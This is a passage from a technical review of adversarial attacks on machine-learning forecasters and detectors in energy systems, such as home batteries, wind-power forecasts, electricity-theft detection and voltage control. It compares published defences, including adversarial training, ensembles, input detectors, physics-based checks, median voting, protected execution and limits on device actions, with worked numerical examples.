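2. It searches for the permitted change that makes the error largest. Lowering both loads and raising the temperature brings the forecast down to 2.13 kW, an error of 0.27 kW.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly so that the forecast from the altered readings moves closer to 2.4 kW.
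4. It discards the altered readings and moves on to other evenings. By the time it returns to this one, the weights have changed, so it starts a new search from the original readings.

For a linear model, the largest possible error on any example is

|y − f(x)| + Σ |wᵢ|·εᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on input i and εᵢ is the most that the attacker can change that input. The second term is 0.17 kW here, and it shrinks only if the weights do. Over many rounds, adversarial training therefore reduces the weights on inputs that the attacker can alter.

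Retraining tends to make the model less accurate because it makes the forecast less sensitive to its inputs. Halving the temperature weight to 0.02 would cut the attacker's largest shift from 0.17 to 0.13 kW. But on an evening 10 degrees colder than usual, the cold would add only 0.2 kW to the forecast instead of 0.4 kW. If 0.4 kW was right, the retrained model would forecast too little even without an attack.

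The defence does not increase the device's memory use or running time, because the finished model has as many weights as before and does the same arithmetic. The extra computation happens on the training computer. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 gradient steps for each attack, which makes training take roughly 100 times as much computation.

Devices that learn on site are an exception. The Zapopan solar box adjusts its weights every day from ordinary readings. Unless it also ran the search for harmful changes to its inputs, those updates could gradually undo any protection the manufacturer had trained into it.

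### Two wind-power forecasters

The clearest older test of adversarial training on energy forecasts is by Heinrich and colleagues (2023). They attacked two kinds of network that predict wind power eight hours ahead. The first, an LSTM, predicted a single wind farm's output from its output over the past 12 hours and the forecast wind speeds for the next eight. They trained a separate LSTM for each of ten farms in Australia. The second was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design that comes from image recognition, which predicted the output of all Germany's onshore wind turbines from maps of forecast wind speed.

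The attacker knew each network completely and could change every wind speed by about 0.5 m/s. Using the power curve of a common turbine, the researchers calculated that such a change should never alter the power output by more than 10% of capacity.

To measure the damage, they proposed the Total Adversarial Robustness Score, which runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). It combines two numbers:

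P = min(1, exp(1 − error under attack / error without attack))

D = min(1, exp(1 − distance to target before attack / distance to target after attack))

score = 2PD / (P + D)

P falls as the forecast gets worse, and D falls as the forecast approaches the attacker's target. For a semi-targeted attack, D uses the distance to the range of values the attacker wants. The score is the harmonic mean of P and D, so it is low if either is low.

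Suppose a battery's true load is 2.4 kW, its unaltered forecast is 2.3 kW, and an attacker aiming for 1.9 kW gets the forecast down to 2.1 kW. The error has tripled, so P = exp(1 − 3) ≈ 0.14. The distance to the target has halved, so D = exp(1 − 2) ≈ 0.37, and the score is 0.20. Under the 2 kW rule, however, the battery still correctly waits. The score measures the attack's effect on the forecast, so a maker would have to check the device's decisions separately.

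Heinrich and colleagues tried four target curves and four target ranges. In the table, errors are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of installed capacity.

| | Wind-farm LSTM, ordinary training | Wind-farm LSTM, adversarial training | National CNN, ordinary training | National CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 12.90% | 13.24% | 5.24% | 6.22% |
| Error, worst of 100 random draws | 13.01% | 13.29% | 5.22% | 6.21% |
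| Error, untargeted gradient attack | 15.30% | 14.99% | 46.18% | 7.77% |
| Robustness score over the eight targets | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.46 to 0.79 |

Adversarial training protected the CNN but lowered its accuracy on unaltered data by about one percentage point. A rough average of the errors suggests that the operator benefits overall if an attacker alters more than about one forecast in 40. For the LSTM, adversarial training was hardly worthwhile. It improved results by 0.31 points under attack but worsened them by 0.34 points otherwise, so the operator would benefit only if an attacker altered more than half of all forecasts.

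The score slightly exaggerates the gap between the two networks, because P depends on how much the error grows relative to its normal size. The attack raised the LSTM's error by 2.4 points, which gives a P of about 0.8. The same rise in the CNN's smaller normal error would give a P of only 0.63. But the CNN's error rose by 41 points, so the attack still affected it far more than the LSTM.

The tests were adaptive in that the attacker used the gradients of the retrained networks. The attacker also made targeted attacks, although the networks had been retrained only on untargeted ones. Doubling the number of steps did not make the attacks more successful. But the researchers tested only the budget used in training, and they didn't run a query attack, which would have helped to rule out gradient masking. Even after retraining, some individual forecasts moved close to the attacker's target.

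### Why one network was so much easier to fool

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains most of the difference. The LSTM received eight wind speeds that the attacker could alter. For each hour it forecast, the CNN received five maps of 100 × 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds. By the √(3n) formula for linear models, the worst change moves the output about 5 times as far as typical random noise with eight inputs, and about 357 times as far with 42,500. The results fit this explanation, since random noise barely affected either network. But the researchers didn't test it, which they could have done by training the CNN on coarser maps.

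The networks also differed in other ways. The attacker could alter everything the CNN received, but couldn't alter the 12 hours of measured output that the LSTM received. The LSTM also seems to have learned roughly how a real turbine behaves. In one example, the attacker had to change the wind speeds by up to about 10 m/s to bring the forecast close to the target, and the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power curve. A network that responds to wind as a turbine does can be wrong only to the extent that the wind data are wrong. Changes of 0.5 m/s moved the CNN's forecast far more than they could move the output of real turbines, so its response had no such basis in physics.

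A home battery's load forecaster, with 25 inputs, looks more like the wind-farm LSTM. The resemblance is encouraging but proves little, because the Swiss load forecaster that Chen and colleagues attacked was also an LSTM and used no weather maps, yet false temperatures raised its error from 1.5% to as much as 11.9%.

### Surges in a household's demand

*Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025), from the University of Denver, addresses the danger that an intruder who controls thousands of air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers could switch them on together to destabilise the grid. To catch this, a detector in each home predicts the next minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes and raises an alarm if the actual consumption is too far from the prediction.

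This isn't evasion in the strict sense, because the meter readings are true. But the surge soon fills the detector's inputs, and the prediction rises to match it. This happened to an ordinary feed-forward network during a three-hour, 12 kW surge, and the gap between predicted and measured consumption soon became too small to trigger the alarm.

In 5% of the training examples, the researchers changed only the latest reading, by 4 to 13 kW, and kept the true next reading as the correct answer, so the network learned not to follow a sudden jump. They chose the direction of each change to reduce the loss, whereas the usual formula increases it. They then tested the detectors on 2,000 surge patterns, with surges of 1 to 100 kW affecting 5% to 100% of the minutes in a year.

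| Detector | Training | Surge minutes detected | False alarms in normal minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Ordinary | 55% | 48% |
| Feed-forward | Single-step | 99% | 5% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51% | 44% |
| LSTM | Single-step | 95% | 12% |
| LSTM | Projected gradient descent | 56% | 39% |
| CNN and LSTM combined | Ordinary | 96% | 6% |
| CNN and LSTM combined | Single-step | 96% | 5% |

Many of these surges were easy cases. Few household connections could deliver 100 kW, so a simple limit would catch the largest ones without a neural network. The result for surges below 20 kW that affected more than 70% of the minutes is more useful. The feed-forward network's detection rate for these rose from 28% to 89%, and its false alarms fell from 85% to 3%.

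For the feed-forward network, adding random surges to the training data worked about as well as adding surges calculated from gradients. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from training on surges, however they are generated. When surges built up gradually, the network caught 80% of the surge minutes instead of 99%. Madabhushi and Dewri did not test an attacker who knew the retrained detector and planned around it.

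The study gives prediction errors only for data containing attacks, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean data. The retrained networks tended to predict too little, which could cause false alarms when a family really does start using more power. The alarm threshold for the feed-forward network could also cause false alarms, because it was the 80th percentile of the scores on validation data, which a fifth of ordinary minutes would exceed. Each score is the error divided by the average of all earlier errors, so attacks lower the scores that follow them. In a home that nobody attacks, false alarms could therefore be much more common than 5%.

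The feed-forward network has about 6,200 weights and takes up 67 kB when loaded, so it fits easily on a small chip. The LSTM takes up 9.9 MB, but most of that is probably software overhead, since its layers contain only about 38,000 weights. Madabhushi and Dewri write that adversarial training also slows prediction, but they don't report prediction times before and after the training, and a network with the same layers does the same calculations whatever its weights are.

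### Voltage control by reinforcement learning

Solar panels and car chargers push the voltage on local lines up and down. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to keep the voltage steady on a simulated grid with 123 connection points. Once an hour, the program set 20 solar inverters along with batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators. Its reward was the negative of a penalty for voltage deviations, energy losses and excessive switching, so values closer to zero are better.

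The attacker knew the program and could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1. If the 0.1 is in the same units as the voltages, it is 10% of the normal voltage, twice the deviation that the grid's limits allow. The attacker could make a normal voltage look dangerously low, so that the program raised it. Allowing changes that large makes the experiment a severe one, but a residual test might well detect some of them.

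Chung and Zhang first trained the program for 1,000 simulated days without attacks, because strong attacks too early had made the training unstable. For the remaining 8,000 days, they introduced attacks with a probability of one half. They trained one version against single-step attacks and another against attacks of 20 steps. The table gives results over 50 test days. A violation is one connection point outside the limits for one hour.

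| Training | Reward, no attack | Single-step attack: reward (violations) | 20-step attack: reward (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 (3,000) | −19.96 (5,437) |
| Against single-step attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 (0) | −10.35 (257) |
| Against 20-step attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 (0) | −8.49 (0) |

Even without an attack, the retrained programs did slightly better than the ordinary one, which is unusual for adversarial training. Chung and Zhang attribute the improvement to the retrained programs having explored a wider range of conditions. But the ordinary program was a weak baseline, with 650 violations when it wasn't under attack, so some of the improvement might disappear in a comparison with a better-trained program.

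The attacks used each retrained program's own gradients, which makes them a fair first test. But they used the same two methods and the same budget as in training. A harder test would use an attacker who plans over several hours, for instance by emptying the batteries in the afternoon so that they can't supply power in the evening.

The connections between the program's four hidden layers alone have about 786,000 weights, which take up 0.8 MB at 8 bits each. That is too large for the smallest microcontrollers, but a utility would run such a program from a control centre for a whole neighbourhood. A program that controls one home battery could be far smaller.

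### Does the protection survive 8-bit rounding?

Makers of small devices usually train a network at full precision and quantise it afterwards, so rounding might spoil what adversarial training achieved. Costa and Pinto tested this with the three image classifiers from their attack experiments. They retrained each one in four ways:

- Adversarial training used projected gradient descent, as in the wind study.
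- Sinkhorn adversarial training adds a loss that pulls the network's representations of clean and altered images together.
- Ensemble adversarial training uses altered images calculated on other networks.
- Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, smoothed so that the output changes less sharply.

The table shows the 8-bit results for CIFAR-10. The attacker calculated the image changes on the full-precision version of each retrained network, then used the altered images against the 8-bit version. AutoAttack keeps each change within a fixed size limit. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, and the last column gives the average Euclidean size of that change.

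| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack | Size of Carlini–Wagner change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | 0.66 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial | 81.3% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 0.65 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 0.26 |

Distillation did nearly as well as adversarial training against AutoAttack. This was probably due to gradient masking, because the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the distilled network with changes no larger than it needed to fool the ordinary network.

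Adversarial training made the network harder to fool. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on most images, but it needed changes two and a half times as large as before, and about twice as large for the other two classifiers. For an energy device, the larger change could make a false reading fail a check that it would otherwise pass.

Quantisation mostly preserved this protection. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network was 69.3% accurate at full precision and 73.2% accurate in 8 bits. Costa and Pinto counted a defence as successful if accuracy fell by less than 20 points, and found that every defence that succeeded at full precision also succeeded after quantisation. In one of the weaker results, under a version of the Square attack, the same network's accuracy fell from 63.5% at full precision to 54.0% in 8 bits.

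A good score in 8 bits doesn't guarantee one at full precision, so a maker shouldn't test only the 8-bit version. Under the same Square attack, the distilled network scored 50% at full precision and 80% in 8 bits. The rounding probably obstructed the attack, as it did with the undefended networks in the section on bench tests.

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by widely varying amounts. The 8-bit plant-disease classifier lost 1 point and the CIFAR-10 classifier lost nearly 6, but the person detector fell from 91.0% to 78.5%. An arc detector that lost that much accuracy would be unusable, because it would miss real arcs or cut the power for no reason. Quantising the retrained networks changed their clean accuracy by less than half a point. The retrained networks need no more memory than the original networks, which Costa and Pinto took from other researchers' work on microcontrollers.

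### Why training on one kind of change may not protect against another

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for the changes that the inner search finds, and it can make the model more vulnerable to others. Suppose a battery maker worries about false weather data and trains the linear model with false temperatures but true loads. Training reduces the temperature weight from 0.04 to 0.02 and raises the weight on the last hour's load from 0.6 to 0.7 to compensate. The weather attacker can then move the forecast by 0.04 kW instead of 0.08 kW, but an intruder at the gateway who lowers the last load reading by 0.1 kW moves it by 0.07 kW instead of 0.06 kW.

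The attack's search method matters even when the budget stays the same. In the voltage study, single-step attacks pushed 92% of the false readings to the edge of the budget, while 20-step attacks pushed only 44% there. A program trained against single-step attacks had little practice with the subtler combinations, and the 20-step attack caused 257 violations. Training against the 20-step attack protected the program from both.

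Protection can also drop abruptly once a perturbation exceeds the budget. The German wind network learned to withstand errors of 0.5 m/s, but its training would not prevent it from failing at 1 m/s. Time shifts, such as those caused by a clock error, can also exceed the budget.

A developer can include several kinds of input change in the training, but this takes more computation and probably lowers clean accuracy further. It makes sense to choose the changes based on the threat model. A forecaster that gets temperature data from a shared feed needs protection against a single smooth, false curve that works across thousands of homes. Training it against 25 unrelated errors in one house might reduce accuracy to stop an attack that nobody could carry out at scale.

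### Ensembles for theft detection

An attacker may find it harder to fool several different models than one. Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin combined three theft detectors in *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, with each passing its output to the next. The first is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct honest customers' consumption, so a poor reconstruction suggests theft. The second is an LSTM, and the third is a feed-forward network.

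The researchers used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes and simulated theft in six ways, much as Li and colleagues did. They also proposed a stronger attack, in which the size of each false change depends on the neighbouring readings, so that the altered day keeps a natural pattern. Under that attack, detection rates fell by 18 to 23 points for separate detectors but by only 1 to 5.5 points for the ensemble.

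Those figures understate how many altered readings went undetected, because altered days made up only 5 to 15% of the test data. If about half of the test data were thefts, then at most 30% of the thefts were altered, and even a detector that missed every one of them would lose no more than 30 points. A fall of 18 to 23 points therefore suggests that the separate detectors missed most of the altered days. By the same calculation, a fall of 5.5 points means that the ensemble missed roughly a fifth of them. That is a large improvement, but a thief who altered readings every day would still go undetected fairly often.

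An adaptive attacker would calculate the input changes using all three networks at once, so this is the attack an ensemble most needs to withstand. Three networks offer less protection if they share a weakness. When an ensemble averages its models' forecasts, an attacker can shift the result by no more than the average of the largest shifts possible in each model. The shift can reach that limit if the same input change is the worst one for every model. This is quite likely with load forecasts, because making an evening look milder than it is should lower all of them.

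Combining models usually improves accuracy on clean data, so the drawbacks are mainly the extra memory and time. With the layer sizes that Takiddin and colleagues chose for the separate detectors, the three networks have between 11 and 12 million weights, or about 12 MB at 8 bits per weight. That would fit easily on a utility's server but not on a microcontroller with 512 KB to 2 MB of memory.

### Robust, Bayesian, smooth and monotonic models

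The case for these alternatives rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with energy devices. Robust regression usually means fitting a model so that a few bad records don't distort it, for instance by minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones. This helps against poisoned or faulty training data but not directly against evasion, because the largest shift an attacker can cause in the prediction after training depends only on the finished weights.

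A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. The device draws several sets of weights, runs the model with each and averages the forecasts. For a linear model, averaging alone gives no protection, because the result is the same as a single forecast from the average weights. The benefit could come from the disagreement between the forecasts. If they range from 1.6 to 2.8 kW, a cautious controller can leave the battery idle. An adaptive attacker would try to shift all the forecasts together.

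Storing a centre and a spread for each weight doubles the size of the model, but the extra memory is modest. The network in the Zapopan box would grow from 11.8 KB to about 24 KB. As with randomised smoothing, the extra runs are a problem mainly for fast devices such as arc detectors.

Smooth models limit how sharply the output can respond to the inputs. Heinrich and colleagues cite Nguyen and Raff, who trained regression networks with a penalty that encourages stable outputs. A maker could base the limit on physics. If the German wind network had been unable to respond more steeply than real turbines do, changes of 0.5 m/s would have moved its forecast by at most 10% of capacity. Its error under attack would then have been at most about 15%, provided that the limit left its normal error at 5%. The network that Heinrich and colleagues attacked reached 46%. Such a limit holds against every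 search method, but only for changes within the attack budget. How much accuracy the model loses on clean data depends on whether real consumption or generation ever changes more sharply than the model can follow.

A monotonic model always responds to a given input in the same direction. For an electrically heated home, the maker could require that the load forecast never rises when the temperature rises, and never falls when a past load reading rises. The highest forecast an attacker can cause then comes from raising every load reading and lowering the temperature as far as the budget allows, and the lowest comes from the opposite changes. Running the model on these two extra inputs therefore gives an exact certified bound, with no additional weights to store.

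The battery could use that bound directly. If the forecast is 1.9 kW but the highest forecast within the budget is 2.07 kW, it would wait. The owner would lose a little on evenings when the readings were accurate and charging would have been safe.

Household power use doesn't always rise or fall monotonically with the model's inputs. A house with both heating and air conditioning uses more power on cold and hot days than on mild ones. A dishwasher that ran in the last hour probably won't run in the next, so a high recent load can be a reason to forecast a lower one. A model constrained to be monotonic can't fit these patterns, which makes it less accurate.

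For theft detection, the same idea would block the attack in which Li and colleagues' simulated thief reported almost no consumption. A detector could be built so that lowering a reading never makes a day look less suspicious. The thief would then have to report more consumption to look honest. But the detector would also flag empty houses and homes with new solar panels, so the utility would need another way to recognise those.

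## Experiments with defences around the model

A maker can also leave the model unchanged and protect it by checking its inputs, securing the hardware or limiting what the device does with a prediction. This suits a company that licenses a model it can't retrain, or one that can't accept lower accuracy.

Few researchers have tested such protection on small devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on models that run on phones and other edge devices: 17 papers on attacks, 44 on defences and ten earlier surveys. Six of the attack papers described adversarial attacks, mostly on phone apps. None of the defence papers addressed these attacks; 27 dealt with model theft and ten with protecting private data.

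Their search method explains part of this gap. They searched Scopus, a database of published research, for papers from January 2019 to December 2025. A paper counted as a defence only if its title, abstract or keywords contained both a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML" and a term such as "defense", "trusted execution" or "obfuscation". The search terms did not include "detection" or "adversarial training". The title and abstract of Omara and Kantarci's paper on their compact detector contain none of the required device phrases, and the count also leaves out Costa and Pinto's tests of adversarial training on 8-bit models. Still, a wider search would hardly have found enough papers to match the 27 on theft.

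### Detectors of altered inputs

In February 2026, just after the review's cut-off, *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) presented a detector for microcontrollers that measures the power a chip draws while it runs a model. Altered inputs tend to produce unusual activations in the network, which slightly change the chip's power use.

To set up the detector, they put a small resistor in the chip's supply line and recorded about 100 power traces for each label the model can give, using unaltered inputs. They used one trace for each label as the template and the others to measure how much ordinary traces differ from it. In use, the detector compares each new trace with the template for the label the model has just predicted. It raises an alarm if an ordinary trace would match the template that poorly less than once in 100,000 times.

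The tests used two microcontrollers and three models, which recognised digits, small pictures and spoken commands. Out of 318,400 inputs, some altered and some not, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Running it on the same chip added about 1.6 ms to a prediction that took 1 ms. Each trace takes up 10 KB, so storing templates of the same length for ten labels would take another 100 KB.

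These results are excellent, but it isn't clear that a cheap chip could reproduce them on its own. The detector filters the power signal around 26 MHz, and the converters built into the two chips take only about 5 million samples a second, too few to record such a fast signal directly. The detection rates may therefore depend on the external converter that Paul and Zuzak also used, which takes 105 million samples a second.

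Another experiment tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked. The attacker started with a large change to the input and shrank it until the alarm stopped. In all 500 runs of each attack, the model had returned to the right label by then. This attacker only shrank the change, though, and a stronger one would search for an input that the model still mislabels but that produces a normal power trace.

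An energy device would raise further problems. A forecaster doesn't output labels, so its maker would have to group forecasts into ranges and record a template for each. Temperature and ageing change a chip's power use, so a battery in a garage would need regular recalibration to avoid false alarms. Even better measurements couldn't reveal an attack that makes a cold evening's readings identical to those of a mild evening last week, because the chip would do the same calculation and draw the same power. A doctored photograph usually contains patterns that no camera would produce, but an attacker targeting a battery model with 25 inputs has plenty of ordinary evenings to imitate.

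Omara and Kantarci's detector is a second neural network that labels each set of meter readings as genuine or false. They designed it for microgrids that can draw power from parked electric cars, and trained it on records from 70 industrial sites, with simulated theft and evasion attacks added. A compact 1.35 MB version was nearly as accurate as the original (92.7% against 94.5%). Quantising the original without their other steps would have left it at 6.5 MB and 89.9% accuracy.

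The detector caught fewer attacks when the attacker had more of its training data. The small version caught 91% of single-step attacks when the attacker had a fifth of the data, and 84% when the attacker had all of it. Attackers who trained a network to generate convincing readings did much better. The full-size detector caught 86% of those attacks at first, but only 61% as the attacker's share of the data rose.

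The small version would fit easily on Huang and colleagues' smart meter but not in the working memory of the Zapopan solar box. It took 0.9 seconds per check on a computer with a graphics processor, so its speed on a meter is unknown. The study also gives no false-alarm rate. If the 7.3% error rate were the same for genuine and false readings, a device that checked its inputs every 15 minutes would raise about seven false alarms a day.

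*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It is designed for general-purpose forecasters, which accept histories of any length. The detector makes one forecast from the odd-numbered readings and another from the even-numbered ones, then compares them. An attacker usually tunes the changes to the whole series, so they work less well on half of it, and the two forecasts disagree. The detector can instead pick the readings at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare.

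The device needs no second model, but it has to run its existing model at least twice more. A model with a fixed input length, like the one in the Zapopan box, couldn't use the method without changes. An attacker might also get past the method with a crude change, such as raising every temperature in the history by 2 degrees. Both halves would then contain the same error, and the two forecasts might agree.

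### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Ma and colleagues set their alarm threshold from clean data alone, by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%. Even at 1%, a device that makes a prediction every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, would raise an average of 0.96 false alarms a day, or about 350 a year. Across 10,000 homes with one such device each, that would be 9,600 false alarms a day.

Nearly all the alarms would be false. Suppose an attacker alters a home's readings for three hours on one evening of the year, affecting 12 predictions, and the detector catches 90% of them. The household would get about 11 real alarms and 350 false ones that year, so only 3% would be real.

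The false alarms would also come in bursts, because one unusual but genuine reading stays in a 24-hour history for 96 successive predictions and could trigger an alarm at many of them. Waiting for two alarms in a row would therefore filter out fewer false alarms than it seems.

The maker could raise the threshold, but Anand and Pappas point out that this also lets larger attacks through. Their detector compares each new reading with the average of earlier forecasts for that moment. If those forecasts are typically off by 0.4 kW and the errors follow a bell curve, the detector must tolerate differences of up to 1.0 kW for a 1% false-alarm rate, or 1.7 kW to cut false alarms to one a year. A kettle can exceed either limit, so real household data would probably need a higher one.

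In theory, AdvScan's threshold would cause one false alarm every three years at this prediction rate, if the chip's power use stayed as it was during calibration.

The detector can also run outside the device. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) judged smart meters too limited to run it and put it in a local control centre that receives readings from many meters. Six small networks each process one kind of evidence, such as the timing of the readings or the spread of the forecast, and a seventh determines whether the input is accepted. The F1 score was above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack tested.

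Their system also repairs the readings it rejects. It finds a similar, clean stretch in the same customer's past readings and uses it to decide how heavily to smooth the suspect ones. This cut the error in the altered inputs by up to 83%. Detection and repair took 8 ms on average and 14.5 ms at worst. Shi and colleagues took their limit of 16 ms from an industry standard, and it also has to cover sending the message, which leaves only 1.5 ms for that in the worst case. A battery that forecasts from its own stored readings, with no link to a control centre, would get no protection.

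### Checks against physics

A residual test needs no examples of attacks either, but it can miss forged readings that agree with one another. Two studies from 2026 examine how often this happens.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, simulated grids with 14 to 200 connection points. Their attacker didn't know the properties of the power lines, so it used a neural network to learn them indirectly from 1,440 past sets of readings. The network had the general form of the power-flow equations built in. They set the residual test to flag 5% of genuine readings, and it flagged 4.9% of the forgeries, so an alarm was no evidence that the readings were false. When the attacker tripled the size of the changes, the test still flagged only 7.6% of the forgeries.

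The attack became easier to detect when the attacker controlled fewer meters. On the smallest grid, the share of forgeries that escaped detection fell slowly at first, then sharply once the attacker controlled too few readings to keep the rest consistent. Securing some meters can therefore help even if the operator can't afford to secure enough to rule out every hidden forgery.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) found that forgeries of this kind can be detectable because they contain too little random error. Real meters make small random errors, and a network trained to reproduce readings tends to smooth them out. On a grid with 14 connection points, the squared residual, scaled by the expected meter errors, was about 41 for genuine readings and 8 for forged ones. The usual test raises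 an alarm only above 57, so it caught none of the forgeries. A test that also raised an alarm below about 25 reached an F1 score of 0.97.

The extra check requires almost no additional computation, because the operator has already calculated the residual. But its F1 score fell to about 0.64 when neighbouring meters' errors were correlated, as they might be if the meters share a clock or a power supply. An attacker could also add random noise back to the false readings.

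The check would work poorly in a single home. The 14-point grid had 41 more readings than unknowns, while a home with four meters and three unknowns has only one more. With one spare reading, genuine residuals are often close to zero. If forging reduced the residual by the same proportion as on the grid, the two-sided test would catch about 6% of forgeries while flagging 5% of genuine readings. A controller could get a clearer signal by adding up the residuals of about 40 successive readings, which would take ten hours at 15-minute intervals.

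Another check works on grids with loops. In a simplified model of the grid, multiplying each line's power flow by its reactance (its opposition to alternating current) gives values that add up to zero around any closed loop. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, built a detector for each loop that learns the reactances from past data, so the operator needs only a map of the lines. Each detector can run locally, although combining their results caught attacks over a wider range of sizes and noise levels. They tested the method on simulated transmission grids. The lines that supply homes often branch outwards without forming loops, and the method can't be used there.

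### Checks against neighbours and other feeds

Checks based on physics can't detect a false outdoor temperature, but comparing it with a second thermometer's reading might. The simplest reliable rule is to take the median, or middle value, of readings from three sources.

The median of two honest values and one corrupted value stays between the honest values, whatever the attacker does. If the honest values are a and b, with a the lower, and the corrupted value is c, then the median is a when c is below a, b when c is above b, and c otherwise.

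For example, suppose two honest feeds report 4.6 and 5.2 °C.

| Corrupted feed | Median of the three | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 5.2 °C | 5.6 °C |
| 35 °C | 5.2 °C | 14.9 °C |
| −10 °C | 4.6 °C | −0.1 °C |
| 4.9 °C | 4.9 °C | 4.9 °C |

In the linear battery model from the theory section, each degree of temperature changes the forecast by 0.04 kW. An attacker who controls one feed can move the median by at most 0.6 degrees, which changes the forecast by at most 0.024 kW. If the device used only one feed, a false value of 35 °C would lower the forecast by about 1.2 kW. The rule takes up almost no memory, but the maker has to pay for two more sources and wait for data from at least two of them.

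The guarantee fails if two sources are wrong, even if they are not both under attack. If the home's own thermometer hangs in the sun and reads 53 °C, as the one in the Zapopan box did, and an accurate feed reports 30 °C, an attacker who sets the third source to 45 °C controls the result. Sources may also share an origin. Three weather apps that repackage the same forecast are effectively one source, and all three would pass on an error from a corrupted satellite.

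Neighbours' readings can serve the same purpose for solar panels, since a cloud darkens a whole street. If the reading from one home is half its usual level while its neighbours' readings are normal, the controller can treat the low reading as suspect. This check would expose tampering at one home, but not a false forecast sent to the whole street. It would also flag homes whose panels are broken or shaded by a new tree, and it requires neighbours to share data about their energy use.

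### Signed data and protected execution

Other defences secure the path that a reading takes from the sensor to the decision. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses it to check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. With secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature on the firmware when the device starts and refuses to run altered code. Protected execution uses barriers built into the chip to keep other software, including malware, away from the model while it runs.

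Small chips can protect a running model with little added delay. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an image classifier on a microcontroller whose secure area has 64 KB of memory. The 76 KB model doesn't fit there, so the system temporarily locks other software out of part of the ordinary memory and runs the model in it. This added 0.83 ms to a prediction that took 1.16 seconds. Producing a signed proof of the result took another 230 ms, which is fine for an hourly load forecast but far too slow for each prediction of an arc detector.

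The proof shows that the right code ran with the right model and read its input directly from the sensor, without interference from other software. An intruder who has taken over the rest of the device's software can't forge the proof.

The system also makes an attack harder to prepare. It encrypts the last layers of the stored model, so somebody who buys a unit can't copy all the weights straight from its memory. The maker can also limit how many predictions the unit will make, which restricts a buyer who wants to query it thousands of times on a bench. The limit can't be too low, because a forecaster that runs every 15 minutes needs to make 35,040 predictions a year.

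None of this shows that a reading reflects the conditions the sensor is supposed to measure. If somebody warms the outdoor thermometer from 5 to 7 °C, the thermometer correctly reports 7 °C, the chip validly signs that value, and the genuine model produces a forecast that is too low. Similarly, if an intruder breaks into a weather service and changes its data before the service signs them, the battery receives a false temperature with a valid signature.

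Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, which matters for a device on an outside wall. Many thermometers are simple components that can't sign their readings, so an installer who tampers with the wiring can choose the reading before any protection applies.

### Limits on what the device may do

A device maker can also limit the harm from attacks that succeed. The limits have to be enforced outside the model, preferably in protected code, so that a false prediction can't override them. They work without recognising an attack, and they also help against ordinary errors. But they still apply on days when the forecast is right, so the examples below use invented numbers to work out the losses as well as the benefits.

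**Bounded set-points.** A set-point is the target value a controller sends to a device, such as a charging rate. In the battery example, capping charging at 2 kW instead of 3 kW would have kept the house's total at 4.4 kW, below the 5 kW limit, despite the false forecast.

Suppose the battery holds 9 kWh and electricity costs €0.20 less per kWh for three hours a night. At 3 kW the battery can fill up in that time. At 2 kW it stores only 6 kWh, so the owner loses €0.60 on every night when a full charge would have been useful.

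A flexible cap would restrict charging less. The controller could limit charging to 5 kW minus the house's present load, which allows 2.6 kW on the cold evening and the full 3 kW on a quiet night. But an intruder at the gateway could falsify the live load reading that this cap depends on, whereas the fixed cap needs no readings.

**Ramp limits** restrict how fast the power can change. If each of the 1,000 batteries in the earlier fleet example can change its power by only 0.1 kW a minute, the 3 MW increase in demand takes 30 minutes, which gives the grid operator time to respond. Demand still rises by the full 3 MW unless somebody intervenes.

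During those 30 minutes each battery stores 0.75 kWh instead of 1.5 kWh. If the cheap period ends before the battery can catch up, the owner loses €0.15. The owner may lose more because such a slow battery can't earn money from services that require a response within seconds.

**A fallback forecast.** The controller could also calculate a simple forecast b, such as the median load at the same hour over the past seven days, and keep the model's forecast f within a distance w of it:

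forecast used = min(b + w, max(b − w, f))

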